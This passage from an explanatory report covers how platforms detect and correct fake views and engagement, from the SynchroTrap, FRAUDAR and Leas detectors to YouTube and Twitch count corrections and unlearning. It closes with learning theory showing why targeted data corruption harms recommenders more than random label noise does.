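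If two accounts each perform ten actions and eight of them match, they have 12 distinct actions between them and a similarity of 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. SynchroTrap links pairs that are similar enough over a period such as a week and treats accounts joined by a chain of links as one cluster. Facebook discarded clusters of fewer than 200 accounts to avoid false alarms. In the remaining clusters, it cancelled only actions that matched other members' actions, which left many genuine clicks by hijacked accounts in place.

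In August 2013, SynchroTrap found 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram, involving more than two million accounts. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed 99% to 100% of the accounts as malicious, depending on the type of action. Other systems at Facebook had missed at least 70% of them. For rogue app installs, the staff also recorded how attackers had obtained the accounts: 28.6% were fake, 42.9% came through malware and 21.4% through trickery. These percentages exactly match 4, 6 and 3 accounts out of 14, so that sample may have been very small.

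Leas, Google's system for detecting fake engagement in YouTube comments, starts from accounts that YouTube's abuse team already knows to be fake. It links users who commented on the same videos in the past 30 days, more strongly if they have more videos in common, then looks for a tightly connected group around each known account. In August 2015, it started from 955 known accounts and found about 24,000 others. About 8,500 of these turned up in more than one search, and all 36 that reviewers sampled were fake.

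The other 15,500 turned up only once. Reviewers confirmed 98 out of 100 as fake, but they chose the 100 from especially dense groups, so the 98% may not apply to looser ones. Google deleted the day's fake engagement from all the accounts it detected, but closed only those it was very confident were repeat offenders.

All these reviews measured precision, so they don't show how many fakes the systems missed. CopyCatch came closest to measuring this, because repeated runs on the same data found fewer and fewer new users. That suggests it had found most of the groups that fit its definition, but it would never find fakes that don't fit.

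### Unusually dense groups

A seller can spread orders over time, but each customer still needs the accounts to act on their item. Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, therefore ignored timing and looked for accounts and items with unusually many links between them. The score of a set S is

g(S) = f(S) ÷ |S|

where f(S) is the total weight of the links inside the set and |S| is the number of accounts and items in it. If every link has a weight of 1, 50 accounts that all Like the same 20 Pages have 1,000 links and score 1,000 ÷ 70, or 14.3. A famous Page and its 100,000 fans score just under 1, because each fan adds only one link.

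FRAUDAR finds a high-scoring set by elimination:

1. Start with all accounts and items.
2. Remove the one whose links to the others have the lowest total weight.
3. Update the totals of everything linked to it and record the new score.
4. Repeat until nothing is left, then return the set that had the highest score along the way.

The algorithm removes an account early if it has only one link, and keeps members of a dense group much longer because they have many links to one another. Hooi and colleagues proved that the set it returns always scores at least half as much as the best possible one.

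The weight of a link is 1 ÷ log(d + 5), where *d* is the item's total number of links. A link to an item with 50 links weighs 0.25, and one to an item with 100,000 weighs 0.09. This keeps the fans of popular items from dominating the search. Fake accounts can follow celebrities to look normal, but those links lead outside the group and don't lower its score. The links would lower the score if the weight depended on the account's number of links instead of the item's.

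Hooi and colleagues tested FRAUDAR on a 2009 copy of Twitter with 41.7 million users. It returned a group of 4,031 followers and 4,313 accounts they followed, with 68% of the possible links between them. Reviewers who didn't know which accounts FRAUDAR had picked judged 57% of the sampled followers and 40% of the sampled accounts they followed to be fraudulent, deleted or suspended. The figure was 12% for randomly chosen users and 25% for users with similar numbers of followers. The group was clearly suspicious, but these results are much weaker than those of the lockstep systems. The reviewers saw only public profiles, so they may have missed some fakes.

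The score can also miss groups in which many accounts target only a few items. If every account is linked to every item, the unweighted score is always below the number of items, however many accounts take part. *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage* (2018) describes a campaign on Weibo, a Chinese social network, in which three million fake accounts followed just 20 customers. Even if every account followed all 20, the group's weighted score would be about 1.3, compared with 3.6 for the 50 accounts and 20 Pages above. *On Finding Dense Subgraphs in Bipartite Graphs* (2018) confirmed in experiments that FRAUDAR handles such lopsided groups poorly, though it did resist camouflage.

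Liu, Hooi and Faloutsos (2019) point out in *A Contrast Metric for Fraud Detection in Rich Graphs* that density searches also tend to flag more accounts than necessary, which leaves more for people to check by hand.

### Methods since 2025

Some recent work speeds up the density search. *Dupin* (2025), for example, runs it in parallel on very large networks. Other researchers have changed what they look for.

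He and Loh start from the weak signals of single sessions and count where the flagged accounts spend their money. If 5% of ordinary customers use a modified phone, a shop with 1,000 orders should have about 50 from such phones, give or take 7. If 990 do, chance is not a believable explanation. In a case of promotion abuse at Grab, the signal alone had a precision of 16%. Counting flagged accounts at each point where money left the platform raised this to over 91%, while catching more than 99% of the known fraudsters.

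Counting suspicious activity by merchant relies on fraudsters having few accounts in which to collect their money, since opening a merchant account requires proof of identity. Videos and songs are much easier to create. Michael Smith spread his fake streams over a huge number of songs, but all the royalties went to him. For fake streams, it may therefore be better to count by payee than by song.

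Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, begin with the items. For each item and period, they measure how far the pattern of ratings departs from what is usual and subtract the departure that chance alone would produce. The result, *d*, averages zero when nothing is wrong. Only then do they look at who was involved, and give each account the score

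sum of (its actions in a period × *d* for that period)

An account builds up a high score by repeatedly appearing where ratings are distorted, while the positive and negative values an active honest user meets tend to cancel out. Guo and colleagues tested this score by planting manipulation in real Amazon reviews. When each fake account took part only once, the score separated fake from real accounts no better than chance (an AUC of 0.5). The AUC rose to 0.797 as they reused the accounts more. In a test that mixed two kinds of manipulation, a measure of repeated joint activity reached an AUC of 0.750 alone and 0.874 when combined with their score.

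The method can't identify accounts that sellers use once and throw away. To apply it to views, a platform would have to replace star ratings with another measure, such as the distribution of watch times. A news event can distort that distribution too, so a high *d* doesn't prove fraud.

### Where the labels come from

A detector that learns from examples needs events or accounts labelled as fake or genuine. Some labels come from human reviewers and others from fraud investigations. Platforms can also buy fake engagement themselves. YouTube's anti-fraud team often does this to study the sellers, according to the 2018 New York Times investigation *The Flourishing Business of Fake YouTube Views*.

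Labels from investigations arrive weeks or months late and cover only part of the fraud. In a credit card case at Grab, police records confirmed 17% of the accounts that He and Loh's method flagged. He and Loh manually checked flagged accounts that had no police label and estimated that at least 87% of all the flags were right. Anyone who treated the unlabelled accounts as honest would have rejected a good detector or trained a new one to ignore fraud.

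Viswanath, Bashir and colleagues warn in *Towards Detecting Anomalous User Behavior in Online Social Networks* that detectors trained on known attacks can't find attacks the platform missed when labelling. In 2016, an employee of RT, a broadcaster funded by the Russian state, bought 30,000 views for three videos. Google reported in 2017 that it had found no evidence of manipulation on RT's YouTube channels, and YouTube later admitted to The New York Times that it had not detected the bought views. In a training set, those views would have counted as genuine.

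### The Inversion

At one point in 2013, bots posing as people generated as much traffic on YouTube as real visitors did. Some employees feared that the site's fraud detection would start classifying fake traffic as real and real traffic as fake, a scenario engineers called "the Inversion".

A detection system could come to treat bots as normal if it learns what normal traffic looks like from everything it hasn't flagged. Suppose it misses 40% of fakes. When 1% of all traffic is fake, only 0.4% of its "normal" examples are fake, but when half of all traffic is fake, 29% are. Bots that run the same software may also resemble one another more than people do, so they could look like the most typical visitors. The system would then flag people for being unusual, and removing those people from its examples would make the next version worse.

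The New York Times doesn't report that the flip happened. YouTube must still have been able to recognise much of the bot traffic to know how much there was. It blamed an attack and made fixes that eased the surge. Labels that don't depend on the detector's own output, such as those from bought views, help protect against this kind of feedback.

By 2018, YouTube aimed to keep fake views below 1% of the total. The New York Times bought views from nine companies that year, and nearly all the orders were filled within about two weeks. YouTube said the sellers had exploited two weaknesses that it had since fixed. The reporter then ordered again from six of the companies, and four delivered in full within a week.

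### Accounts run by language models

Language models make an account's history less reliable as evidence, because they can easily fill it with plausible activity. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that wrote posts, made pictures and videos to go with them, and published everything without human help. It worked on every platform they tested.

Their report includes an analysis by Cyabra, a company that studies fake accounts. Older bots mostly interacted with one another, which made them stand out as a dense cluster. Newer ones connect with real users and write comments that fit the conversation under posts by journalists and influencers. Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles that discussed Russian drones entering Polish airspace in September 2025 and classified 22% as fake. That figure depends on Cyabra's own methods and reviewers.

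Making fake accounts behave more realistically helps small campaigns more than bulk buyers. A campaign that wants to influence a debate may need only a few convincing comments. An order for 10,000 likes still requires thousands of accounts to act on one item, usually by a deadline, and good writing doesn't hide that pattern. Detection methods that look for shared targets should therefore remain useful against bulk orders, although convincing histories will make it harder to tell the accounts in a group from real fans.

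### Agents that act for real users

AI agents cause the opposite problem, since they can look like bots when they are doing what a real person asked. An agent may use an automated browser in a data centre and click much faster than its owner would. Suppose such agents produce 2% of the genuine events in the base-rate example, and the detector flags 90% of those events. False alarms rise from 990 to about 2,750, and precision falls from 49% to 26%. Making the detector more lenient would let more view bots through.

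Agents could also act in sync without anyone coordinating them. If thousands of people ask the same model for a good pair of headphones, their agents may open the same pages within the same hour, from IP addresses belonging to the same company. SynchroTrap would count these as matching actions.

Platforms could ask the companies that run AI agents to confirm that each agent works for a different customer, and then record agents' clicks separately from people's. If a thousand people sent their agents to shop for headphones, this check would keep the platform from treating those visits as fake. A seller could still get past it by paying a thousand people to send their agents to one video.

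## How view counts are corrected, and what correction leaves behind

A platform that has identified a fake view can remove it from four separate records. Removing it from one leaves the others unchanged.

| Record | What depends on it | What a correction involves |
|---|---|---|
| Public count | What viewers and sponsors see | Subtracting fake views from a displayed number |
| Paid count | What advertisers owe and creators earn | Refunding advertisers and withholding creators' share |
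| Training log | What the next version of the recommender learns | Deleting or marking individual rows |
| Trained model | What people see recommended now | Training again, or adjusting the learned numbers |

Anyone can track a video's public count, and researchers can see the paid count if they upload the video and buy the adverts themselves. The training log and the model are internal to the platform, so most of the evidence on corrections is about the public and paid counts.

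### Deletions and audits on YouTube

In December 2012, YouTube deleted two billion views from the channels of record companies such as Universal and Sony, as Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues (2024) recount in *Fake views removal and popularity on YouTube*. It isn't clear that all of them were fake. One newspaper headline they cite called the views "fake or 'dead'".

Before February 2014, YouTube checked views for spam immediately after they occurred. That month, it announced in *Keeping YouTube Views Authentic* that it would also recheck view counts periodically and remove fraudulent views "as new evidence comes to light". Later checks can find more fake views because a group of fake accounts becomes recognisable only after it has acted on several videos. But any fake view that passes the first check counts as real until a later one finds it.

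### Public counts and advertisers' bills

In *Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals*, Marciel, Cuevas and colleagues (2015) tested how YouTube, Dailymotion, Vimeo, Myvideo.de and TV UOL corrected view counts. They uploaded their own videos and sent bots to watch them. They used random strings of characters as titles so that few real people would find the videos. In a trial run, 209 such videos on YouTube got only 21 outside views in three months.

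The first bots did not imitate human viewers, and each watched a single video 100 to 500 times a day. YouTube's public counter excluded all of these views. Dailymotion counted nearly all of them at 100 views a day and 85% at 500, while the other three services counted more than 95%.

Marciel and colleagues also tested whether the counters rejected views by real people. YouTube left out 2.4% of views by volunteers recruited on social media and 10.3% of views by paid crowd workers. Dailymotion left out 10.9% and 12.2% respectively. They treat all of these as errors, but the paid workers watched for money rather than out of interest, so some of the rejections may have been right. The volunteers' views give a better estimate of the false-alarm rate, although YouTube's 2.4% is only eight views out of 330.

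For 20 days, bots watched each video 20 times a day, including the adverts in full. As one would expect, Dailymotion was stricter about paid views than public ones, counting 97% of the fake views publicly and 72% as paid. YouTube, surprisingly, counted only 7% publicly but 82% as paid.

Marciel and colleagues then bought adverts on their own videos to see what an advertiser would pay. According to a release from Carlos III University of Madrid, *Internet video portals do not control views well* (2016), bots viewed two of the videos 150 times. The public counter showed 25 views, but Google charged the researchers for 91, so they paid for at least 66 views that the public counter had rejected.

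Google charged €5.65 for those 91 views and had not refunded it more than eight months later. On two other videos, Google noticed the fake traffic within days, refunded €4.85 and suspended the uploader's advertising account. YouTube told the researchers that it accepted their results as valid. The experiments show that a platform can recognise a view as fake for one purpose and still charge for it, but they are more than a decade old, and YouTube may bill advertisers differently today.

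### Corrections to 270,000 French videos

Castaldo and colleagues studied corrections from the outside on a much larger scale. For 17 months from January 2021, they recorded the view counts of 270,133 videos from 1,064 French news and politics channels, checking each video every hour for a week after publication.

YouTube's data service reports only a video's current view total. Viewers can't undo a view, so if the total falls, YouTube has removed some. But many corrections don't lower the total. If a video gains 500 views in an hour and YouTube removes 200, the total still rises by 300.

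To find these hidden corrections, the researchers recorded another 1,934 videos every five minutes, as often as YouTube updated its counts. They used these videos to train a classifier that estimates whether a correction occurred in a given hour, based on the views in the 12 hours before and after, the time of day and the video's age. Hourly counts alone missed about 56% of the removed views. With the classifier, the share missed fell to 31% according to the study's table, or 29% according to its text. The classifier also added false corrections equal to 9% of the true total.

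After this reconstruction, Castaldo and colleagues found corrections on 90% of the channels and 78.5% of the videos. YouTube had removed about 22.5 million views, or 0.5% of the total. If the classifier made the same errors on the full dataset as in the test, the real number was closer to 29 million. Both numbers include only the fake views that YouTube found.

Most of the corrections were small, so the 78.5% sounds more alarming than it is. More than 80% of the removed views came from 20% of the videos, which leaves an average of fewer than 30 for each of the other corrected videos. On the 20 most popular channels, removed views equalled between 0.1% and 0.17% of real views. On some smaller channels they equalled 40% of real views, or about 29% of the views YouTube had originally counted.

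### How late the corrections came

YouTube made most of its corrections in batches at around 4 and 5 p.m. It removed an average of more than 16,000 views at 5 p.m., compared with a few dozen at most other hours. Views were concentrated on a video's first day and removals on its second. The number of separate corrections peaked on the second day and again on the sixth.

Only about 10% of the removals took place before a video had reached 80% of its real views, and 54% came after the video had stopped gaining views. Recommendations change faster than view counts are corrected. When Castaldo and colleagues looked at the top 20 trending videos on seven different days, only a quarter were more than a day old.

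These figures show when YouTube removed views, but not how long the fake views had been in the count. If somebody bought views on the fifth day and YouTube removed them on the sixth, the correction came late in the video's life but took only a day.

Videos that YouTube corrected mostly after the fourth day averaged about three times as many views as those it corrected earlier, and almost four times as many as uncorrected videos. Late correction could explain this, because fake views that stay up longer have more time to attract recommendations and real viewers. However, Castaldo and colleagues say they can't infer causation. Popular videos may attract more fake views, or something else may increase both. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know when the fake views arrived, which YouTube doesn't publish, or find something that affects fake views without affecting real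 ones.

Popular videos may also have later corrections simply because they keep getting new views. A video that nobody watches after the second day has few new views for YouTube to remove on the sixth. This pattern would appear even if fake views had no effect on anyone.

The study also found that channels with more real views had more removed views, in nearly constant proportion. It gives the formula *c* = 62.67 × *v*^1.0348, where *c* is removed views and *v* is real views. This can't be right, because a channel with a million real views would have about 100 million removed ones. The variables are probably swapped. A channel with 10,000 removed views would then have about 860,000 real ones, which is much more plausible. We would also expect a nearly constant proportion if every channel picked up a little automated traffic along with its audience, so this finding is weak evidence that fake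 views make channels popular.

### Live counts on Twitch

A live stream leaves much less time for correction. Viewers choose between streams by looking at the current count, so removing fake viewers the next day comes too late to affect that choice.

Twitch introduced stricter bot detection on 21 August 2025. According to PPC Land (2025), total viewership was 24% lower on 22 August than a week earlier, and 23% lower on 24 August. By 26 August, some channels were back at their usual numbers. Twitch denied that it had withdrawn the new system and said that the third-party data behind these figures was wrong. tos.gg's *Twitch Caps Viewbotters, Emmett Shear* (2026) put the initial fall at about 20% and the lasting one at about 10%. Some of the rebound probably came from sellers adapting their bots, but outside data can't separate this from ordinary changes in the audience.

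Twitch bases the temporary cap it announced in May 2026 on data about each channel's past genuine audience, and lengthens the penalty for repeat violations. It notifies the streamers it caps and lets them appeal, but doesn't name them publicly, according to the statement reproduced in The Streaming Handbook's *Twitch's New War on Viewbotting* (2026).

The first caps seem to have started on 28 May. Robinson (2026) reports an analyst's estimate that about eight of the top 250 streamers were clearly capped that day and together had 88,000 fewer viewers than their 90-day average. Dempsey, in *Twitch enforces viewership caps against alleged viewbotting*, describes the most dramatic case, that of Richard "FaZe Banks" Bengtson, who had recently averaged well over 20,000 viewers and dropped below 2,000. Dempsey stresses that nobody has established whether Bengtson paid for bots.

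A cap is a crude correction. Suppose a channel's past genuine audience was 500 and Twitch caps its displayed viewer count at that number. If 2,000 bots join 500 real viewers, the displayed count is correct. If only 300 real viewers turn up, the count can still include 200 bots. If the real audience grows to 800, the count leaves out 300 people, though they can still watch.

Twitch can apply a cap without knowing which viewers are fake, which is useful when bots are hard to recognise. But a cap can't clean a training log, because it doesn't identify which rows to delete.

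In Dexerto's *Twitch responds to concerns streamers are defrauding advertisers with viewbots*, Twitch's chief product officer, Mike Minton, said that the company uses separate systems to check advert traffic and to calculate the viewer count. He said that advertisers don't pay for views by bots, and that Twitch checks the traffic again before creators' advert revenue appears. If true, this would be the reverse of what Marciel and colleagues found on YouTube, but it is the company's own account. To test it, an outside researcher would need to control the bots, the adverts and the channel, as in their study.

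### Wrongful penalties and sabotage

Minton also said that Twitch accepts a "very tiny amount" of viewbotting to avoid removing real viewers from small streamers' counts. Wrongly removing one viewer cuts the displayed audience of a channel with ten viewers by 10%, compared with 0.01% for a channel with 10,000.

A platform can also identify every bot correctly and still punish the wrong person, because the bots' behaviour doesn't show who paid for them. In a Twitch company post, DiPietro (2016) announced legal action against seven sellers of view bots and warned people against using bots on their own or other people's channels. Fans may also buy viewers for a streamer they like without asking.

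Suppose a platform detects bots perfectly, but outsiders bought the bots for one in ten of the affected channels. A tenth of its penalties would fall on innocent streamers. The precision figures for detection systems don't include this error, because they measure whether accounts are fake, not who bought the engagement.

Harsh penalties can also create more victims by making sabotage worthwhile. A rival gains from sending bots to another channel if

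chance of a penalty × value of the penalty to the rival > price of the bots

Removing only the fake viewers does a channel almost no harm, because the channel returns to the count it would have had anyway. Capping the count is almost as harmless to a channel with a stable audience, but it hurts one that is growing. Suspending a channel's income, as Google did in Marciel and colleagues' test, does the owner much more harm.

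Mitch Jones, a streamer whose count appeared to be capped at 3,000, said the policy encourages people who dislike him to send bots, according to Robinson. Jones also said his real audience was larger than the cap. Outsiders can't check the size of his audience or the source of any bots. Streamers who use bots themselves can also blame people who dislike them, and Clownfish TV reported that Kick's Bijan Tehrani predicted famous ones would.

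In June 2026, Twitch introduced an optional cap on the displayed viewer count, which streamers can set if they think somebody is sending them bots. Gaming Careers' *Twitch Will Now Let You Cap Your Own Viewer Count* notes that it was at first available only to Partners, Twitch's more established streamers. The cap stays on until the streamer removes it, so it can hide a real surge in viewers. It only keeps the displayed count from being inflated, and Twitch's announcement doesn't make clear whether using it prevents a penalty.

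### Recommendations already made

Deleting a fake view can't take back the recommendations it has already caused, and the genuine views they brought stay in the log.

The simplified matrix factorisation model shows how much this can matter. A target video started with a predicted preference of 0.002 among a popular video's 100,000 fans, and 500 fake accounts raised this to 0.17. Suppose that, before the platform deletes the fakes, they bring in 150 real fans, the number implied by the earlier illustration with *b* at 0.9. Now 155 real fans have watched the target instead of five. Training from scratch on a perfectly clean log gives

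41 × 155 ÷ (41 × 155 + 99,845) = 0.06

The target's score is still about 29 times what it was before the attack. Another video the same fans would have liked just as much but never saw stays at 0.002.

The platform could correct part of this by training its recommender on clicks per impression instead of total clicks. It could also give less weight to clicks that came from recommendations during the attack. But it would need to know which recommendations the fake views had caused, so it would have to rerun the recommender for that period without those views.

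### Weights already learned

A model recommends items using its learned weights, and deleting rows from the log does not change those weights. In the example, the target keeps its score of 0.17 until the platform retrains the model or adjusts it directly.

Many systems continue training from their existing weights instead of starting over, because this takes less computing. The effect of the fakes then fades gradually. If each update closes a tenth of the gap between the current score and the score that the clean log supports, the target video's score is still about 0.023 after 20 updates, which is 11 times its proper score, even if no real fans followed the fakes. The fading may take longer if few people encounter the video, because the model then has little new evidence about it.

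Retraining a model from scratch removes the direct influence of every deleted row, but the platform must have kept the original rows in enough detail to match them to the views it has judged fake. It must also recalculate anything it derived from those rows, such as view totals that the model uses as inputs, and retrain any other model that learned from this model's outputs. Because YouTube finds more fake views every day, it would also have to decide how often to repeat the process.

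Machine unlearning is meant to turn a model trained on the full log into one that is the same, or nearly the same, as a model trained without the fake rows, with less computation than retraining would take.

This is easy in the simplified example, because the target's score is one sum divided by another. Each of the 500 fake accounts added 41 to both sums, so the platform can subtract their contributions:

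(20,705 − 20,500) ÷ (120,700 − 20,500) = 0.002

In full matrix factorisation, a similar subtraction works for one video's vector as long as the users' vectors stay fixed. But the fake views also changed the real users' vectors during training, and through them the vectors of other videos. The platform would have to correct each vector in turn and repeat the process until they all settled. In a neural network, each training step starts from the weights that the previous steps produced, so an early fake view affects everything the network learns afterwards. The network has no separate sums to subtract from, so methods that use less computation than retraining have to estimate the effect.

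Another approach is to divide the accounts into groups, train a separate model on each group and combine their predictions. To remove one account's influence, the platform retrains only the model for that account's group. This works well when one person asks a company to delete their data, but badly for bought views, which come from many accounts at once. If 500 fake accounts are spread at random over 100 groups, on average fewer than one group will be free of them, so nearly every model needs retraining. Putting suspicious accounts in the same few groups would help if the platform suspected them before training.

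All these methods remove only the fakes the platform has found. If it detects half of the 500 accounts and retrains from scratch, the other 250 still give the target a score of about 0.09.

Platforms could instead keep new views out of training until they have had time to check them. Castaldo and colleagues suggest slowing YouTube's recommender to match the speed of its corrections, and hiding or reducing the displayed count during a video's first few hours. Since removals were concentrated on the second day, a two-day delay might keep out many of the fakes that YouTube eventually finds. But most of a news video's audience would have watched it before the model could train on its views.

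## Why adversarial corruption does more damage than random error

No platform finds every fake, so recommenders always learn from logs that are partly false. The harm depends more on where the false records fall than on how many there are. A learner can overcome random errors with more data, even if nearly half the labels are wrong, but when someone chooses the errors, corrupting a few per cent of the data can do damage that no amount of further data repairs.

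### Errors by chance

*Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) sets out the standard model of random corruption. A learner receives examples with yes-or-no labels and has to find the rule behind them. Each correct label flips with probability η, independently of the example and of every other flip. In the paper's illustration, a customs official learning to recognise smugglers sometimes overlooks a hidden stash or stops an innocent traveller.

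If η is 1/2, the labels are coin tosses and contain no information. Below that, the learner can choose the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. The correct rule disagrees only with the flipped ones, a share η of the total. A rule that is wrong on a share *d* of the examples disagrees with a share

d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η)

The first term covers examples where the rule is wrong and the label is right, and the second covers the reverse. Because 1 − 2η is positive, a wrong rule always does worse on average than the correct one, and the gap shows up with enough examples. The number of examples that guarantees this grows with 1/(1 − 2η)², so it is 25 times as many as with clean labels at a flip rate of 40%, and 2,500 times as many at 49%.

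### Errors by design

In the malicious error model, which Valiant (1985) introduced in *Learning Disjunction of Conjunctions*, each record has a fixed probability *f* of coming from an adversary. The adversary can know the correct rule and the learner's method, and can invent the whole record, not just its label. Kearns and Li (1993) proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that a learner can guarantee an error below ε only if

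f < ε ÷ (1 + ε)

For an error of 10%, malicious records must make up less than 9.1% of the data. For an error of 1%, the limit is 0.99%. Random flips can reach nearly 50% in both cases.

The statistician Peter Huber described a similar model, in which the data are a mixture:

(1 − f) × P + f × Q

P is the distribution of genuine records, and Q, the distribution of false ones, can be any distribution. In Huber contamination, as *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) explains, the adversary may choose Q with full knowledge of P and the learner's method, but must draw the false records independently from Q. An order for 5,000 views of one video fits this model well, with Q putting all its weight on that video.

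Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, study a stronger adversary, who sees the entire dataset before choosing which records to replace. If a learner's rule always gives the same answer for the same input, the lowest error the learner can guarantee against this adversary is about 2*f*, roughly twice as high as with malicious errors. Buyers of views can usually add records but not remove other people's, so the two weaker models are more realistic for them. Somebody who controls hijacked accounts might be able to do both.

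### Why more data does not help

Kearns and Li's proof describes two situations that produce identical data. Suppose a learner has 1,100 records of videos people liked, of which 1,000 are genuine. In the first situation, people like video X but not video Y. A hundred of the genuine records show X, and the adversary adds 100 false ones that show Y. In the second, people like Y but not X. A hundred of the genuine records show Y, and the adversary adds 100 false ones that show X.

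Either way, the learner sees 100 records of X, 100 of Y and 900 of other videos. The adversary falsifies the records of disliked videos in the same way, so those records don't help either. With ten times as much data, the learner would see 1,000 records of each disputed video and still have no basis for choosing between them. If it guesses wrong, it misjudges 10% of the genuine records. The false records make up 100 of 1,100, or 9.1%, which is exactly Kearns and Li's limit.

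Random flips can't create this kind of tie. As long as η is below 1/2, correct labels on average outnumber wrong ones for every video, and more data makes the majority clearer.

A learner can reduce the damage by recommending X half the time and Y half the time, which makes it wrong on only 5% of the genuine records in both situations. Kearns and Li wrote that their results also hold for rules that randomise, but this example shows that the limit above does not apply to them. Blanc (2026) proves in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* that the lowest error a learner can guarantee is *f* ÷ (1 − *f*) with fixed answers and half of that with randomised ones. Even with randomised answers, more data can't bring this error down to zero.

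These limits assume the most harmful adversary possible, so they show how much harm a given share of fakes could do, not how much a typical purchase of fake engagement does. The crude attacks in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, for instance, had almost no effect.

### What flips do to a ranking

Let *p* be the probability that a person prefers item A to item B. If labels flip at rate η, the log records a preference for A when the person has one and the label stays the same, or when the person doesn't and the label flips. The recorded probability is

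p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η = (1 − 2η)p + η

With a flip rate of 20%, a true preference of 0.9 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.6 becomes 0.56. The gap shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, but the order stays the same, as it does for any flip rate below 1/2. Items therefore keep their ranking if there is enough data to measure the smaller gaps.

This holds only if every item has the same flip rate. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) gives a version of the formula in which the rate varies. Suppose people like one video with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.7. If 40% of the first video's labels flip and 10% of the second's do, the recorded like rates are 0.58 and 0.66. Both are still above 1/2, so a system that only predicts whether most people like each video is still right, but a system that ranks the videos puts them in the wrong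 order.

Menon and colleagues prove that the order survives some uneven noise, such as when flips are most common for items whose true probability is close to 1/2. Honest mistakes may follow this pattern, since people make more errors when a case is hard to judge, but there is no reason for fake engagement to follow it. YouTube's corrections were also very uneven across channels, so the remaining errors probably are too.

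An average error rate can hide this problem. In an example from Angluin and Laird, the correct label for each of two items is "yes". The first item makes up 10% of the data and 60% of its labels flip, while the second makes up 90% and 48% of its labels flip. The average flip rate is 49.2%, which is below 1/2, and the correct rule therefore disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. But a rule that labels the first item "no" and the second "yes" disagrees with only 47.2%, so the learner picks this wrong rule however much data it has.

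Developers also use noisy labels to compare models. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) found that random label flips don't change which of two models has the higher AUC, but can change which has the lower logistic loss, a common training target. A platform that compares models by logistic loss could therefore choose the worse one, even when the noise doesn't change the order of its items.

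### The same number of errors, scattered or aimed

Suppose a log contains 10,000 pairs of items, A and B, with 100 votes on each pair, 60 of them for A. Flipping 0.5% of the million votes at random changes 5,000 of them and leaves A with 59.9% on average. If someone instead adds 5,000 false votes for B, 25 on each of 200 pairs, A's share in those pairs falls to 60 votes out of 125, or 48%.

| What happens to the log | A's average share in the affected pairs | Pairs reversed |
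|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 0 |
| 5,000 random flips across all pairs | 59.9% | 0 |
| 5,000 added votes for B, spread evenly over all pairs | 59.7% | 0 |
| 5,000 added votes for B, 25 on each of 200 pairs | 48% | 200 |

Random flips could reverse a pair only if at least 11 of them fell on A's 60 votes. The chance of this happening anywhere in the log is less than one in a billion. The third row shows that the same false votes for B reverse nothing when they are spread thinly, so direction alone doesn't make false votes effective.

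The false votes in the last row are 0.5% of the whole log but 20% of the votes on each affected pair. The second contamination fraction determines the result. If a pair has *n* genuine votes and a share *p* of them favour A, an attacker needs more than

(2p − 1) × n

false votes to reverse it. When *p* is 0.6, this is just over a sixth of the pair's final total, whatever the size of *n*. But the number of votes the attacker has to buy rises in proportion to *n*.

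| Genuine comparisons per pair | False votes needed to reverse one pair | Pairs that 5,000 false votes can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 1,666 |
| 100 | 21 | 238 |
| 10,000 | 2,001 | 2 |

Rarely seen items are the cheapest to move in a ranking because they have few genuine votes to outweigh. Even if 99.5% of a platform's votes were genuine, hundreds of its rankings could be wrong. Reversing the order of two obscure items may not be worth much, since few people look at them. But new items also start with few genuine votes, so the cheapest items to move are often the ones that buyers of fake votes want to promote.

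### Weak links between groups of items

Sometimes even the contamination fraction of each item is a poor guide to the damage. *Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) studies a model in which each item has a score *w* and item *i* beats item *j* with probability wᵢ ÷ (wᵢ + wⱼ). It assumes unlimited comparisons of each pair, so that chance plays no part, and an adversary who then falsifies the results for some pairs.

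In one example, five items have scores of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21, and the log contains comparison results for seven pairs. The adversary changes only the results for the three pairs that link the first two items to the others. All seven results then fit the scores 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, so nothing in the data looks inconsistent, even though the weakest item now ranks second.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that a learner can recover the true scores only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, honest pairs outnumber falsified ones among the pairs that link the groups. An adversary therefore needs to falsify few pairs when two groups are sparsely connected. Suppose a service has 1,000 songs in each of two languages. Listeners have compared every song with all the others in its own language, but with only one song in the other language. That makes a million pairs, of which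 just 1,000 link the two languages. An adversary who falsifies 500 of those links can make it impossible to tell how the two groups rank against each other. Only 0.05% of all pairs are then false, and no song has more than one false result among its 1,000.

When the compared pairs are chosen at random from all possible pairs, the limit is much higher. The true scores can be recovered if the adversary falsifies less than about a quarter of each item's pairs. The limit is a quarter because, when the items are divided into two equal halves, about half of each item's pairs cross the divide, and the adversary needs to falsify more than half of those.

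### Means, medians and breakdown points

One extreme value can move an average a long way. Statisticians measure an estimate's resistance to such values with the breakdown point, the smallest share of false data that can push the estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Frank Hampel introduced the idea in 1968, according to Davies and Gather (2005).

Suppose five people watch a video for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 minutes, and fake viewers then each record 600 minutes.

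| Fake viewers | Mean (minutes) | Median (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 103.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 174.3 | 5 |
| 4 | 268.9 | 6 |
| 5 | 302 | 303 |

A single fake record can move the mean by any amount, while the median stays within the range of the genuine values until half the records are fake. The share of fake records needed to make an estimate arbitrarily wrong is called its breakdown point, and in large samples it is 0 for the mean and 1/2 for the median. Loh (2023) notes in the lecture slides *Robust statistics* that no estimate can have a breakdown point above 1/2 if it shifts along with the data, so that adding a minute to every value adds a minute to the estimate. *Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (2022) shows a similar limit for voting, where no algorithm can recover items' scores once half of the voters are malicious.

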